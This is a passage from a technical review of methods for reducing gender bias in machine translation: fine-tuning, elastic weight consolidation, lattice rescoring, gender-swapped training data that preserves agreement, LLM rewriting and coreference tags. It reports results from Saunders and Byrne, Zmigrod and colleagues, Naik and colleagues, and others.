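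The other WinoMT scores mostly improved too. At convergence, the German system produced 0.9 masculine forms for every feminine one, compared with 3.4 before, and ΔS fell from 13.4 to 6.3. In Hebrew, ΔS fell only from 26.4 to 21.0, so the system still did much better on people whose gender matched the stereotype for their job, even though its accuracy rose by 21 points. The Spanish ΔS is hard to interpret because the original system's low value came from translating almost everyone as masculine.

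To check whether accuracy had risen simply because the systems learned feminine job titles they had rarely seen, Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that occurs in WinoMT, which left 216 sentences, and replaced the removed sentences with ones such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still rose to 71.2 per cent in German, 64.1 in Spanish and 56.5 in Hebrew. These gains were about three fifths of the early-stopping version's gain in German and three quarters in Spanish, but only about a third in Hebrew. The German and Spanish systems had therefore mostly learned something more general than a list of words.

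### Elastic weight consolidation

One way to limit forgetting is to make it costly to change the weights that matter most for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by adding a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

*L*′(*θ*) = *L*(*θ*) + *λ* Σⱼ *F*ⱼ(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ⱼᴮ)²

*L*(*θ*) is the ordinary loss on the new sentences, *θ*ⱼ is the current value of weight *j*, and *θ*ⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased system. *F*ⱼ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the original system's predictions are to that weight. The constant *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty.

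Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 4 and another has 0.1, and fine-tuning would move both by 0.5. The penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for the second, each multiplied by *λ*. Fine-tuning will therefore tend to fit the new sentences by moving the second weight, which ordinary translation depends on less.

With EWC, the German system reached 74.2 per cent accuracy with a BLEU score of 42.2. Its accuracy was about four points lower than with early stopping, but its BLEU score fell by only 0.5 points instead of 1.9. The trade-off was better still in Spanish (67.8 per cent and 27.2 BLEU) and Hebrew (65.2 per cent and 23.3 BLEU), where EWC recovered almost half of the lost BLEU while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

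Developers choose how much forgetting to accept when they set *λ*. Saunders and Byrne chose a value that balanced accuracy and BLEU, and expected that training to convergence would further raise accuracy but lower BLEU.

### Lattice rescoring

Lattice rescoring avoids most of this compromise by using two models. The original system supplies the wording, and the fine-tuned system decides only on gender. It takes three steps:

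1. Translate the sentence with the original system. For "the doctor", it might produce *der Arzt*.
2. List the versions of this translation that differ only in the gender of their words. *Der* can become *die* and *Arzt* can become *Ärztin*, which gives four candidates: *der Arzt*, *die Ärztin*, *der Ärztin* and *die Arzt*.
3. Calculate how probable each candidate is under the fine-tuned system, given the whole English sentence, and keep the most probable one.

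A lattice is a compact network that stores all these candidates, with one version along each path. The debiased system assigns each candidate **y** a probability *p*_DB(**y** | **x**), where **x** is the English source. The result is the most probable **y** in *P*(**y**_B), the set of variants of the original translation **y**_B. Saunders and Byrne approximate this with beam search, which follows only the few most promising paths.

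| Version | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Rescoring with the early-stopping model | 42.7 | 74.5 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 23.9 | 58.4 |
| Rescoring with the converged model | 42.5 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 68.4 | 23.6 | 63.8 |

The converged German model lost 6.2 BLEU points when it translated by itself. When it was used only to choose between gendered forms, it lost 0.2 points and kept 86 per cent of its gain in accuracy. ΔS fell to 1.5, the lowest of any German version. The early-stopping model raised German accuracy by 14.4 points with no loss of BLEU.

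Rescoring could in principle damage grammar. The list of alternatives covers the whole vocabulary, not just words for people, so *die Gabel* (the fork) can become the ungrammatical *der Gabel*. The candidates for "the doctor" also include *die Arzt*, and only the fine-tuned model's higher scores for grammatical German keep it out of the translation.

BLEU barely changed in any of the three languages, which suggests that rescoring did not often introduce agreement errors on ordinary text. Rescoring can change only gender forms, so frequent errors would have lowered the score. But a few wrong articles might not noticeably lower BLEU, or corrections elsewhere could offset them. Counting agreement errors before and after rescoring would settle the question, but Saunders and Byrne did not do this.

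### Rescoring commercial translations

Rescoring requires only the finished translation, so it also works on systems whose weights and training data are secret. Saunders and Byrne applied their converged models to the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems. Gender accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
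|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

The German systems were 25.5 points apart before rescoring and within 3.6 points of each other afterward. Microsoft's ΔS in German fell from 30.2 to 4.0. After rescoring, accuracy depended much more on the rescoring model and the list of alternatives than on how biased the first translation was. These tests covered only WinoMT, so they did not measure how rescoring affects the commercial systems' general quality.

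Hebrew gained less from rescoring than German or Spanish did. On Saunders and Byrne's own systems, rescoring with the converged model kept 59 per cent of that model's gain in Hebrew, compared with 82 per cent in Spanish. They attribute this to the weak original Hebrew system, which was trained on a small amount of unvaried text. Rescoring can replace the masculine word for "doctor" with the feminine one, but it can't correct the gender of a noun that the first translation got wrong or left out.

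The commercial results suggest that limited training data is only part of the explanation. Commercial Hebrew systems presumably had much more training data, yet rescoring brought them to between 62.5 and 64.6 per cent, about the same as Saunders and Byrne's own system (63.8 per cent). The list of alternatives may also be a cause. Saunders and Byrne built it with programs that analyse word forms for German and Spanish, but for Hebrew they used a small set of gendered suffixes, which probably missed some of the forms needed.

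### Where the BLEU loss came from

Fine-tuning alone raised gender accuracy but lowered translation quality. Rescoring with the same fine-tuned models kept most of the gains in accuracy while BLEU hardly changed, which is evidence that accuracy and quality don't conflict. The loss in quality must have come mainly from what else the models unlearned during fine-tuning, and an obvious cause is that the 388 training sentences had nearly identical structure. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing ordinary sentences into the new training data.

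A more direct test would be to fine-tune the same systems on 388 equally repetitive sentences that have nothing to do with gender. If BLEU fell just as far, narrow data would fully explain the drop. Without that control, there could still be a small conflict between gender accuracy and general quality, and the 0.2 points that German lost under rescoring are consistent with one. Still, the results show that a large gain in gender accuracy need not come with a large loss of general quality, at least on these measures.

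The WinoMT results are weaker evidence about grammar, because WinoMT does not check whether other words agree with the noun. Both the training set and WinoMT use templates about people's jobs, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to ordinary prose. Both also recognise only two genders. Each training sentence mentions only one person, so it is unclear whether the system will give one person's gender to another when a sentence mentions more than one.

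When a source sentence doesn't specify someone's gender, as in "The doctor had been busy", Saunders and Byrne expect a translator to follow convention and use the masculine. They also didn't measure whether fine-tuning on equal numbers of sentences about men and women changes this.

### Fine-tuning language models to translate

Developers now often build translators by fine-tuning large language models on translation tasks. Most of this training does not target gender, but it affects how models handle it. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, compared three such translators with the general models behind them. They used 1,582 pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the system got both versions right. They also replaced the pronoun with "they" and counted how often the systems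 chose a masculine noun. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Spanish pairs correct | Masculine after "they", Spanish | German pairs correct | Masculine after "they", German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.4 | 85.6 | 20.4 | 87.3 |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 43.6 | 77.7 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 20.4 | 87.4 | 23.9 | 86.1 |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 72.2 | 73.4 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 87.0 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 89.4 |

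All three translators used the pronoun to choose gender far more reliably than the models they were built on. TowerPlus was the most accurate, but it also had the strongest preference for masculine forms when no pronoun indicated gender, even stronger than Gemma 2's. A system can therefore become much better at inflecting words for a person whose gender is known while keeping or strengthening its masculine default.

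Manna and colleagues tested how the translators use the pronoun by switching off some of their attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They chose the heads that attended most to the pronoun while the translator was generating the job title and its article. In TowerInstruct's Spanish translations, switching off 6 of 1,024 heads changed the preferred article from feminine to masculine in 74.7 per cent of cases, but from masculine to feminine in only 6.2 per cent. Switching off random heads had little effect. TowerPlus was more robust: switching off 15 of its 672 heads produced these changes in 19.2 and 0.6 per cent of cases, respectively. This asymmetry suggests that the translators default to a masculine form and that the word "she" overrides it.

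Manna and colleagues also checked agreement directly, which is rare. The article's gender matched the noun's in 97 to 100 per cent of translations, so the gains in gender accuracy did not come with widespread errors like *die Arzt*. The check does not cover adjectives, participles or nouns for things.

Better general translation does not automatically improve gender accuracy. In earlier tests on Italian, Manna and colleagues measured Llama 2's gender accuracy before and after each of two stages of further training. The model's developers had reported that the first stage, which used large amounts of translated and single-language text, improved general translation quality, but accuracy on women barely changed, from 23.3 to 22.6 per cent. The second stage, which taught the model to follow translation instructions, raised accuracy on women to 52.0 per cent and overall accuracy by 11 points,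 but accuracy on men fell from 78.4 to 72.9 per cent.

Fine-tuning can also make a translator less responsive to instructions about gender. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English examples. They then told it to make the person in each sentence male or female, even where this contradicted the English pronouns. The table shows how often it complied in Spanish, with COMET scores for general Spanish–English translation and average scores on general tests such as mathematics and coding:

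| Version | COMET | General tests | Followed gender instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 66.8 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 18.2% |
| With 800 gender examples and 800 general ones | 87.0 | 61.7 | 77.9% |

Translation quality improved slightly, but compliance with gender instructions collapsed. EWC preserved most of the model's general abilities but didn't help it follow gender instructions. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training keeps changing the same weights that control gender, so a fixed penalty can't keep them stable.

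Adding gender examples solved the problem only when the instruction had the same wording in training and in the test. When Scholz and colleagues used different wordings, compliance was 17.5 per cent, no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned to respond to a particular prompt.

A system can score low on this test and still translate gender accurately, because the instruction contradicts the source and one that follows the English pronoun will fail. The fall to 17.8 per cent could partly reflect closer attention to the source. The fall matters most to users who know something the text doesn't reveal, such as the cook's gender in an ambiguous sentence, and want to tell the system.

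Some developers include gender tasks in their training from the start. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator for 38 European languages whose instruction data include gender bias mitigation among the tasks that follow translation. Adding this group of tasks barely affected the quality of translation from English, with COMET staying at 0.87 and BLEU falling from 36.71 to 36.57. The comparison did not measure whether the tasks reduced bias. *Translate With Care* (2025) evaluated both pronouns and quality for a fine-tuned translator, but its target language was English, whose articles and adjectives have no gender, so it could not test whether they agreed with their nouns.

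Another option is preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of translations where one is better than the other, rather than from single correct translations. A pair could differ only in gender, with *la doctora está cansada* ("the doctor is tired") preferred to *la doctora está cansado*, which would train agreement directly. Rescigno and colleagues suggest using their annotated English–Italian translations this way in future work. Scholz and colleagues did not include preference tuning in their comparison, but they cite research in which related methods, which train a model on its own outputs, often caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

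## Swapping gender in training sentences without breaking agreement

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence to a model's training data. If the data contain "He is an engineer", the method adds "She is an engineer", so that "engineer" appears equally often with both pronouns. The copies come from ordinary text, so they are more varied than Saunders and Byrne's 388 template sentences.

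In English, most gender swaps can be made with a list of word pairs. In *Rewriting History* (2025), swapping the pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in language models of two sizes. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes rules that swap gender throughout whole novels. Human editors read the entire swapped text of *The Great Gatsby* and changed only about 38 of its 3,407 sentences.

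The same approach fails in French, as a sentence about a happy German soldier shows:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Le soldat allemand est très content. |
| Only the noun swapped | Le soldate allemand est très content. |
| Correct feminine version | La soldate allemande est très contente. |

Four of the six words have to change. Making every masculine word feminine would not work either. If the soldier wears *un casque lourd* (a heavy helmet), those three words must stay masculine because *casque* is a masculine noun regardless of who wears the helmet. A program therefore has to work out which words agree with the soldier.

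### Finding the words that must change

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, do this in four steps:

1. Parse the sentence. A program identifies each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, and links it to the word it depends on. It links *allemand* to *soldat*, for example.
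2. Change the tag of the chosen noun from masculine to feminine, or the reverse.
3. Infer which other tags must change, using a Markov random field.
4. Reinflect the words. A second model produces the form that fits each new tag, such as *allemande*.

A Markov random field is a probability model that scores how well neighbouring values fit together. Here the neighbours are words that the parse links. The probability of a sequence of tags **m**, given the parse tree *T* and the parts of speech **p**, is

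Pr(**m** | *T*, **p**) ∝ ∏ *φ*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ) · *ψ*(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ | *p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ, *ℓ*),

where the product runs over all links in the tree. The factor *ψ* scores how well the tags of two linked words agree, given their parts of speech and the type of link *ℓ*. The factor *φ*ᵢ equals a constant *α* if word *i* keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes, so a larger *α* leads to fewer changes. The model learns *ψ* from ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, so nobody has to write pairs of masculine and feminine sentences for it.

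Suppose *ψ* is 10 when an adjective matches its noun and 1 when it does not, and *α* is about 2.7, the value Zmigrod and colleagues chose. Once the noun is feminine, a feminine adjective scores 1 × 10 = 10 and a masculine one scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7. The adjective therefore has a 10/12.7, or about 79 per cent, probability of becoming feminine.

Two nouns joined by "and" often differ in gender, so *ψ* might be only 2 for a match between them. The second noun then scores 2 if it changes and 2.7 if it does not, so it keeps its gender. This explains a typical error. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), changing *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* may leave *escritor* masculine, although both nouns refer to the same person. The model has no information about coreference. Adding it would create loops in the tree, and the program could not calculate the best tags exactly.

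### How accurate the swaps were

Zmigrod and colleagues trained the model for Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. For Spanish and Hebrew, native speakers also swapped the gender of people in 136 and 111 sentences by hand, which gave a standard for comparison. The table compares the model with simple handwritten agreement rules, in per cent:

| Measure | Spanish, rules | Spanish, model | Hebrew, rules | Hebrew, model |
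|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (changed tags that needed changing) | 97.0 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Recall (tags needing change that were changed) | 51.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 | 62.4 |
| F1 | 67.2 | 82.3 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| Correct word forms | 86.3 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 |

The model missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. The accuracy for word forms looks better because most words should stay as they are. Judging from the published scores, only about a fifth of the tags needed changing, so a program that changed nothing would have got about 80 per cent of them right.

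The reinflection step was more reliable. Its accuracy was 97.8 per cent in Spanish, 95.2 in Hebrew, 98.3 in Italian and 93.2 in French.

### Effects on stereotypes and grammar

To test the effect on language models, Zmigrod and colleagues took a million Wikipedia sentences in each language. They trained one model on the original text, one with copies in which they had changed only the noun, and one with copies in which they had also repaired agreement.

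They measured stereotyping as the log probability of a masculine phrase minus that of its feminine counterpart, using nouns for people with "good", "bad", "smart" and "beautiful". They measured grammaticality as the log probability of a correct phrase minus that of a phrase with a mismatched noun. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the results were:

| Phrase or score | Original text | Only nouns swapped | Agreement repaired |
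|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| *La ingeniero buena* (ungrammatical) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |
| Stereotyping (the aim is 0) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Grammaticality (higher is better) | 3.25 | 0.25 | 4.05 |

The published stereotyping score for the middle column is 6.2, but the phrase scores above it give 3.8. By either figure, swapping only the noun did not reduce the stereotype, and it made the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* more probable than the correct *El ingeniero bueno*. Also repairing the agreement reduced the stereotype and made the model's grammar slightly better than with the original text.

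Across the four languages, the full method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It also harmed grammar less than swapping only the noun, except in Hebrew, where the swaps were less accurate than in Spanish. The test phrases contain no verbs, which Hebrew also marks for gender, and no nouns for things.

### When bias scores miss the damage

Some researchers still swap gendered words from a list without correcting agreement in the rest of the sentence. Galea and Borg (2025) did this for Maltese in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, using 193 word pairs, and found grammatical errors in 25.5 per cent of a sample of 200 swapped sentences. Correcting all the swapped sentences by hand was impractical.

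Even so, Galea and Borg judged the method the most effective of the four they tried. They used CrowS-Pairs, which measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely than its counterpart. A score of 50 is neutral. One Maltese model moved from 55.4 to 49.2, and the other from 51.2 to 48.8, which is about as far from neutral as before. They did not test whether the method made the models' grammar worse.

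In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) swapped gendered words in Wikipedia text using translated word lists, and they don't mention repairing agreement. With training data in one language, the distance from neutral in Spanish rose from 4.3 to 22.8 points for the multilingual model mBERT but fell from 8.6 to 0.3 for XLM-R, a similar model. In German, it also rose for mBERT and fell for XLM-R. Ungrammatical training text may have contributed to the increases, but Liang and colleagues measured only bias.

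### Swapped sentences for translation

Translation data need the gender swapped in both the source sentence and its translation. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) applied the four-step method to translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose short sentence pairs whose English side had exactly one job title and one gendered pronoun. They swapped the English pronoun, then used the Markov random field to swap the job title and the words that agree with it in the translation.

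They had to patch three weaknesses:

- In French and Italian, the model rarely marked determiners, such as "the" and "a", for change. Naik and colleagues marked every determiner attached to the job title.
- The reinflection model often left the job title itself unchanged and did poorly on determiners, whose form can depend on the next word. They looked up both in a dictionary instead.
- Prepositions and articles can merge. Spanish *de* and *el* form *del*, while *de la* stays as two words, so they wrote rules for contractions in each language.

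Naik and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. In forward translation, a system translates the swapped English sentence, and in back-translation, it translates the swapped Spanish, French or Italian sentence into English. Both produced worse data, probably because the translation systems had the same bias that the data were supposed to correct. For example, if a system translates a female soldier as *le soldat*, the new training pair repeats the error.

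Filtering can make forward translation usable. In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) translated existing English sentences about women or men and discarded every output that contained a word of the other gender. Gender accuracy on WinoMT rose by up to 11.2 points. BLEU changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points in the five languages they tested.

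Choubey and colleagues' filter does not distinguish people from things, so it would reject a correct German sentence about a woman and her table because *Tisch* (table) is masculine. The added sentences about women therefore contain almost no masculine nouns, and the researchers did not test whether this affects agreement with masculine nouns.

### Swapped data against handcrafted data

Naik and colleagues fine-tuned the same systems on their swapped data and on the handcrafted set of Saunders and Byrne. The swapped sets, including the originals, had 413 sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. Accuracy is for WinoMT, in per cent, and BLEU is for the WMT19 news test in Spanish and Italian and the WMT15 test in French:

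| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | French accuracy | French BLEU | Italian accuracy | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 37.0 |
| Handcrafted | 76.8 | 40.3 | 78.2 | 39.0 | 56.8 | 36.2 |
| Handcrafted and ordinary | 75.9 | 41.0 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 |
| Swapped | 77.2 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 40.1 | 57.3 | 36.8 |
| Swapped and ordinary | 77.2 | 41.3 | 73.4 | 39.7 | 58.0 | 37.1 |
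| All three | 78.8 | 41.3 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 60.2 | 36.9 |

In Spanish, the swapped data matched the accuracy of the handcrafted set without its one-point loss of BLEU, although the handcrafted set lost only 0.2 to 0.6 points on three older tests. In French, the handcrafted set was 7.6 points more accurate than the swapped data, but it lowered BLEU by 1.2 points, while the swapped data lowered it by 0.1.

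Higher accuracy did not always mean less stereotyping. In Spanish, ΔS fell only from 17.9 to 16.9 with the swapped data, but to 12.0 with the handcrafted set, because the swapped data had improved accuracy by similar amounts on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles.

Training on swapped data also introduced a new grammatical error in the French systems, which often translated "she" as *il* ("he"). For "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", one produced *La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture*. This counts as a success on WinoMT because the driver is correctly female, but the pronoun does not agree with *conductrice*. The original system and those trained without swapped data did not show this pattern.

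Naik and colleagues traced the error to faulty swaps. In one sentence, the program changed "he" to "she" in English and *le client* to *la cliente* in French, but left *il* unchanged. In other sentences, the English pronoun referred to someone other than the person with the job title. A system trained on either kind of pair learns to translate "she" as *il*. The reverse error did not appear, perhaps because "he" was about three times as common as "she" in the original sentences, so most swaps produced "she". Spanish and Italian often omit subject pronouns, which left fewer opportunities for the mistake.

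### Mixing in ordinary sentences

The "ordinary" data in the table are random samples from the original training text, 200 sentence pairs for Spanish and 500 each for French and Italian. Adding them to the handcrafted set recovered 0.7 of the 1 BLEU point lost in Spanish and half of the loss in French, and raised the Italian score above its starting point. It also lowered accuracy by about one point in Spanish and Italian, but by six in French.

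This supports the view that narrow training text causes much of the forgetting, and the method requires neither a penalty on weight changes nor a second model. The French result is less encouraging, because recovering half of the lost BLEU erased a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

Ordinary sentences made less difference to the swapped data, which already came from the same text. Results for Spanish did not change, and Italian improved slightly in both accuracy and BLEU. In French, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and BLEU fell by 0.4, although Naik and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their discussion.

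### Templates for languages without gender

Basque does not mark gender, so often only a name or a word such as "mother" shows whether a person in a sentence is a man or a woman. In *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, Corral and Saralegi (2022) studied translation from Basque into Spanish. Swapping gender in real Spanish text risks breaking agreement, so they wrote templates with slots for a person and a job. One template produces *Mikelek erizain izan nahi du* and its Spanish translation, *Mikel quiere ser enfermero* ("Mikel wants to be a nurse").

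They fine-tuned a system on a mixture of ten ordinary sentences to every template sentence. In a second version, they marked each name or gendered noun in the Basque text as male or female, and added templates with two people. The table shows how often the systems gave a job title the wrong gender, in per cent, with BLEU for news:

| System | One woman | Women, two people | Men, two people | Women, biographies | BLEU |
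|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.3 | 50.7 | 6.2 | 25.9 | 37.9 |
| With one-person templates | 2.8 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 37.8 |
| With gender marks and two-person templates | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 37.8 |

The one-person templates almost eliminated the error in similar sentences and barely affected BLEU, but nearly quadrupled errors on men in sentences with two people. The system had learned to give everyone in a sentence the same gender. The second version completely corrected this overgeneralisation on the test templates.

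The one-person templates hardly helped with real Wikipedia biographies, where the system often didn't recognise foreign names as female. Marking the names by gender helped a lot there. The variety of templates mattered more than the number of examples. With the same 32,200 examples and gender marks, using ten templates of each kind instead of one reduced wrong genders in one-person sentences from 7.7 to 1.7 per cent.

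Corral and Saralegi also collected about 42,000 sentences for each gender from Spanish biographies and machine-translated them into Basque. Back-translation is safer here than in Naik and colleagues' experiments because people wrote the Spanish sentences with correct agreement, and Basque has no gender endings to get wrong.

### Large language models as rewriters

Large language models can rewrite a sentence without a parser, a dictionary or rules for contractions. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to correct training data for a Microsoft system that translates English speech into Spanish and Italian. The existing translations mostly made the speaker male.

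GPT-4 was asked to write masculine and feminine versions of two million sentences with first-person pronouns, changing as few words as possible. The feminine version of the Italian *mi sono sentito bene* ("I felt good"), for instance, changes *sentito* to *sentita*. When given ten examples and asked to explain its reasoning, GPT-4 used the correct form for 94 per cent of the words that agree with the speaker's gender in Spanish and 93 per cent in Italian. Without the reasoning, it sometimes also changed the gender of words referring to other people.

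Fine-tuning on the rewritten data raised gender accuracy for female speakers on MuST-SHE from 10.1 to 87.1 per cent in Spanish and from 8.8 to 84.7 per cent in Italian. Accuracy for male speakers fell by less than two points. BLEU for female speakers rose by 3.9 points in Spanish and 2.5 in Italian, while BLEU for male speakers fell by 0.7 and 0.1 points respectively.

Ordinary sentences made up a fifth of the fine-tuning mixture. BLEU fell when the share was smaller, and accuracy for women fell when it was larger.

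GPT-4's 94 per cent is well above the Markov random field's 74 per cent recall in Spanish, but the two tests used different sentences and counted different words, and Bansal and colleagues did not compare the methods directly. *GeNRe* (2025) found a similar difference in a related task, gender-neutral rewriting in French, where instruction-tuned language models made far fewer agreement errors than smaller models fine-tuned for the task.

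Language models still make mistakes that a word list cannot make. They can change any word, while the rules in *Matriarchy Classics* can change only gendered words. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes swapping words for social groups, including ethnic groups. A language model avoided ungrammatical phrases such as *een zwart* ("a black") by adding the missing noun. But it also wrote *marokkaan broeders* instead of *marokkaanse broeders* ("Moroccan brothers"), and turned *iemand zwart maken*, an idiom for discrediting someone, into the meaningless *iemand wit maken*.

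Developers can combine the two approaches by limiting what a model may change. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn existing translations into all-masculine and all-feminine versions. One of its methods lets a translation model choose only among gender variants of the original wording, as in lattice rescoring. This prevents changes of meaning like the one in the Dutch idiom, but the model must still reject mismatches such as *el secretaria*.

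A stricter filter can remove the most useful examples. For *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to create masculine and feminine versions of sentences in 20 languages, and professional translators agreed with 94.5 per cent of the gender labels they checked. To avoid faulty pairs, the researchers kept only those that differed by at most two letters in a single word. This excluded many Slavic sentences, which often mark gender on several words, and would also exclude the French sentence about the soldier. They built the pairs for testing, but the same filter on training data would remove the sentences that teach a model to change an article, a noun and two adjectives together.

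## Inflecting the right person

WinoMT checks the gender of only one noun, so a system can score well on it without working out whom the pronoun refers to. In "The farmer ran faster than the tailor because she was in shape", "she" is the farmer, and the tailor's gender is open. A German translation needs *die Bäuerin* for the farmer but can use either *der Schneider* or *die Schneiderin* for the tailor. To find out whether a system uses coreference, one can change "she" to "he" and see which nouns change:

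| Invented system | With "she" | With "he" | Correct on WinoMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses coreference | die Bäuerin, der Schneider | der Bauer, der Schneider | Both |
| Copies the pronoun's gender to everyone | die Bäuerin, die Schneiderin | der Bauer, der Schneider | Both |
| Makes everyone masculine | der Bauer, der Schneider | der Bauer, der Schneider | Only "he" |

The second system overgeneralises. Making the tailor a woman is acceptable in any one sentence, but here the system bases the tailor's gender on a pronoun that refers to the farmer. Copying the farmer's gender also makes the German less clear. After *die Bäuerin* and *der Schneider*, *sie* ("she") can only mean the farmer, but after *die Bäuerin* and *die Schneiderin* it could mean either woman.

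### Measuring the second person

The handcrafted sentences that Saunders and Byrne used for fine-tuning mention only one person each. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) tested whether the resulting gains came from copying the pronoun's gender to any person in the sentence. They extended WinoMT to record the gender of the person the pronoun doesn't refer to. L2 is the share of sentences in which that person's noun has the pronoun's gender, and ΔL2 is the change in L2 from the original system.

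On a set with equal numbers of men and women, a system that always makes the second person masculine has an L2 of 50 per cent. If its L2 rose by 27 points, it would be making the second person feminine in 54 per cent of the sentences with "she". A general shift towards feminine forms would not raise L2, because it would add as many matches in sentences with "she" as it removed in sentences with "he".

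Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned the earlier German and Spanish systems on the handcrafted sentences, leaving out job titles that occur in WinoMT, and on four versions with gender tags. A tag is an extra symbol after a noun that tells the translator which gender to use, shown here as (F) or (M). During testing, they put the correct tag on the person the pronoun referred to, except for the system trained without tags. Accuracy is in per cent and ΔL2 in points:

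| Fine-tuning data | Example | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| No tags | the trainer finished her work | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| Tag and pronoun | the trainer (F) finished her work | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| Tag only | the trainer (F) finished the work | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people | the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
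| Pairs of job titles | the trainer (F), the choreographer (M) | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

Without tags, accuracy rose by 22 points in German and 17 in Spanish, but L2 rose even more. The pronoun's gender appeared more often on the noun for the other person than on the noun for the person it referred to. A system that had learned coreference would show the opposite pattern. Saunders and colleagues suggest that training on sentences about one person teaches a system to inflect whichever person comes first. In about two thirds of the WinoMT sentences, that is the person the pronoun does not refer to.

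Tagging the right noun did not solve the problem when the training sentences contained only one person. The system trained with "tag only" had the highest accuracy in German, but its L2 rose by 24 points. Adding a second person with a different tag almost eliminated the copying. This lowered German accuracy by about five points compared with the untagged data but raised Spanish accuracy by 14. Lattice rescoring, which all the systems used, kept BLEU within 0.3 points of the original.

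### Where the tags come from

Training on sentences with two tagged people taught the systems to follow a tag, but not to find the person a pronoun refers to. When Saunders and colleagues removed the tags from the test sentences, accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent in German and 47.9 per cent in Spanish, slightly below the original systems. A system that relies on tags therefore needs a person or another program to work out first whom each pronoun refers to.

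They tried this with RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Its tags agreed with human ones in 84 per cent of the WinoMT sentences, equally often for men and women and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. With these tags, the systems trained on sentences with two people reached 79.9 per cent accuracy in German and 77.7 in Spanish. ΔL2 rose to 3.7 and 6.4, as expected when some tags mark the wrong person. German accuracy was higher than with the correct tags (77.4 per cent), so differences of two or three points between these systems may not mean much. Each test sentence has only one pronoun, and ordinary text is often harder.

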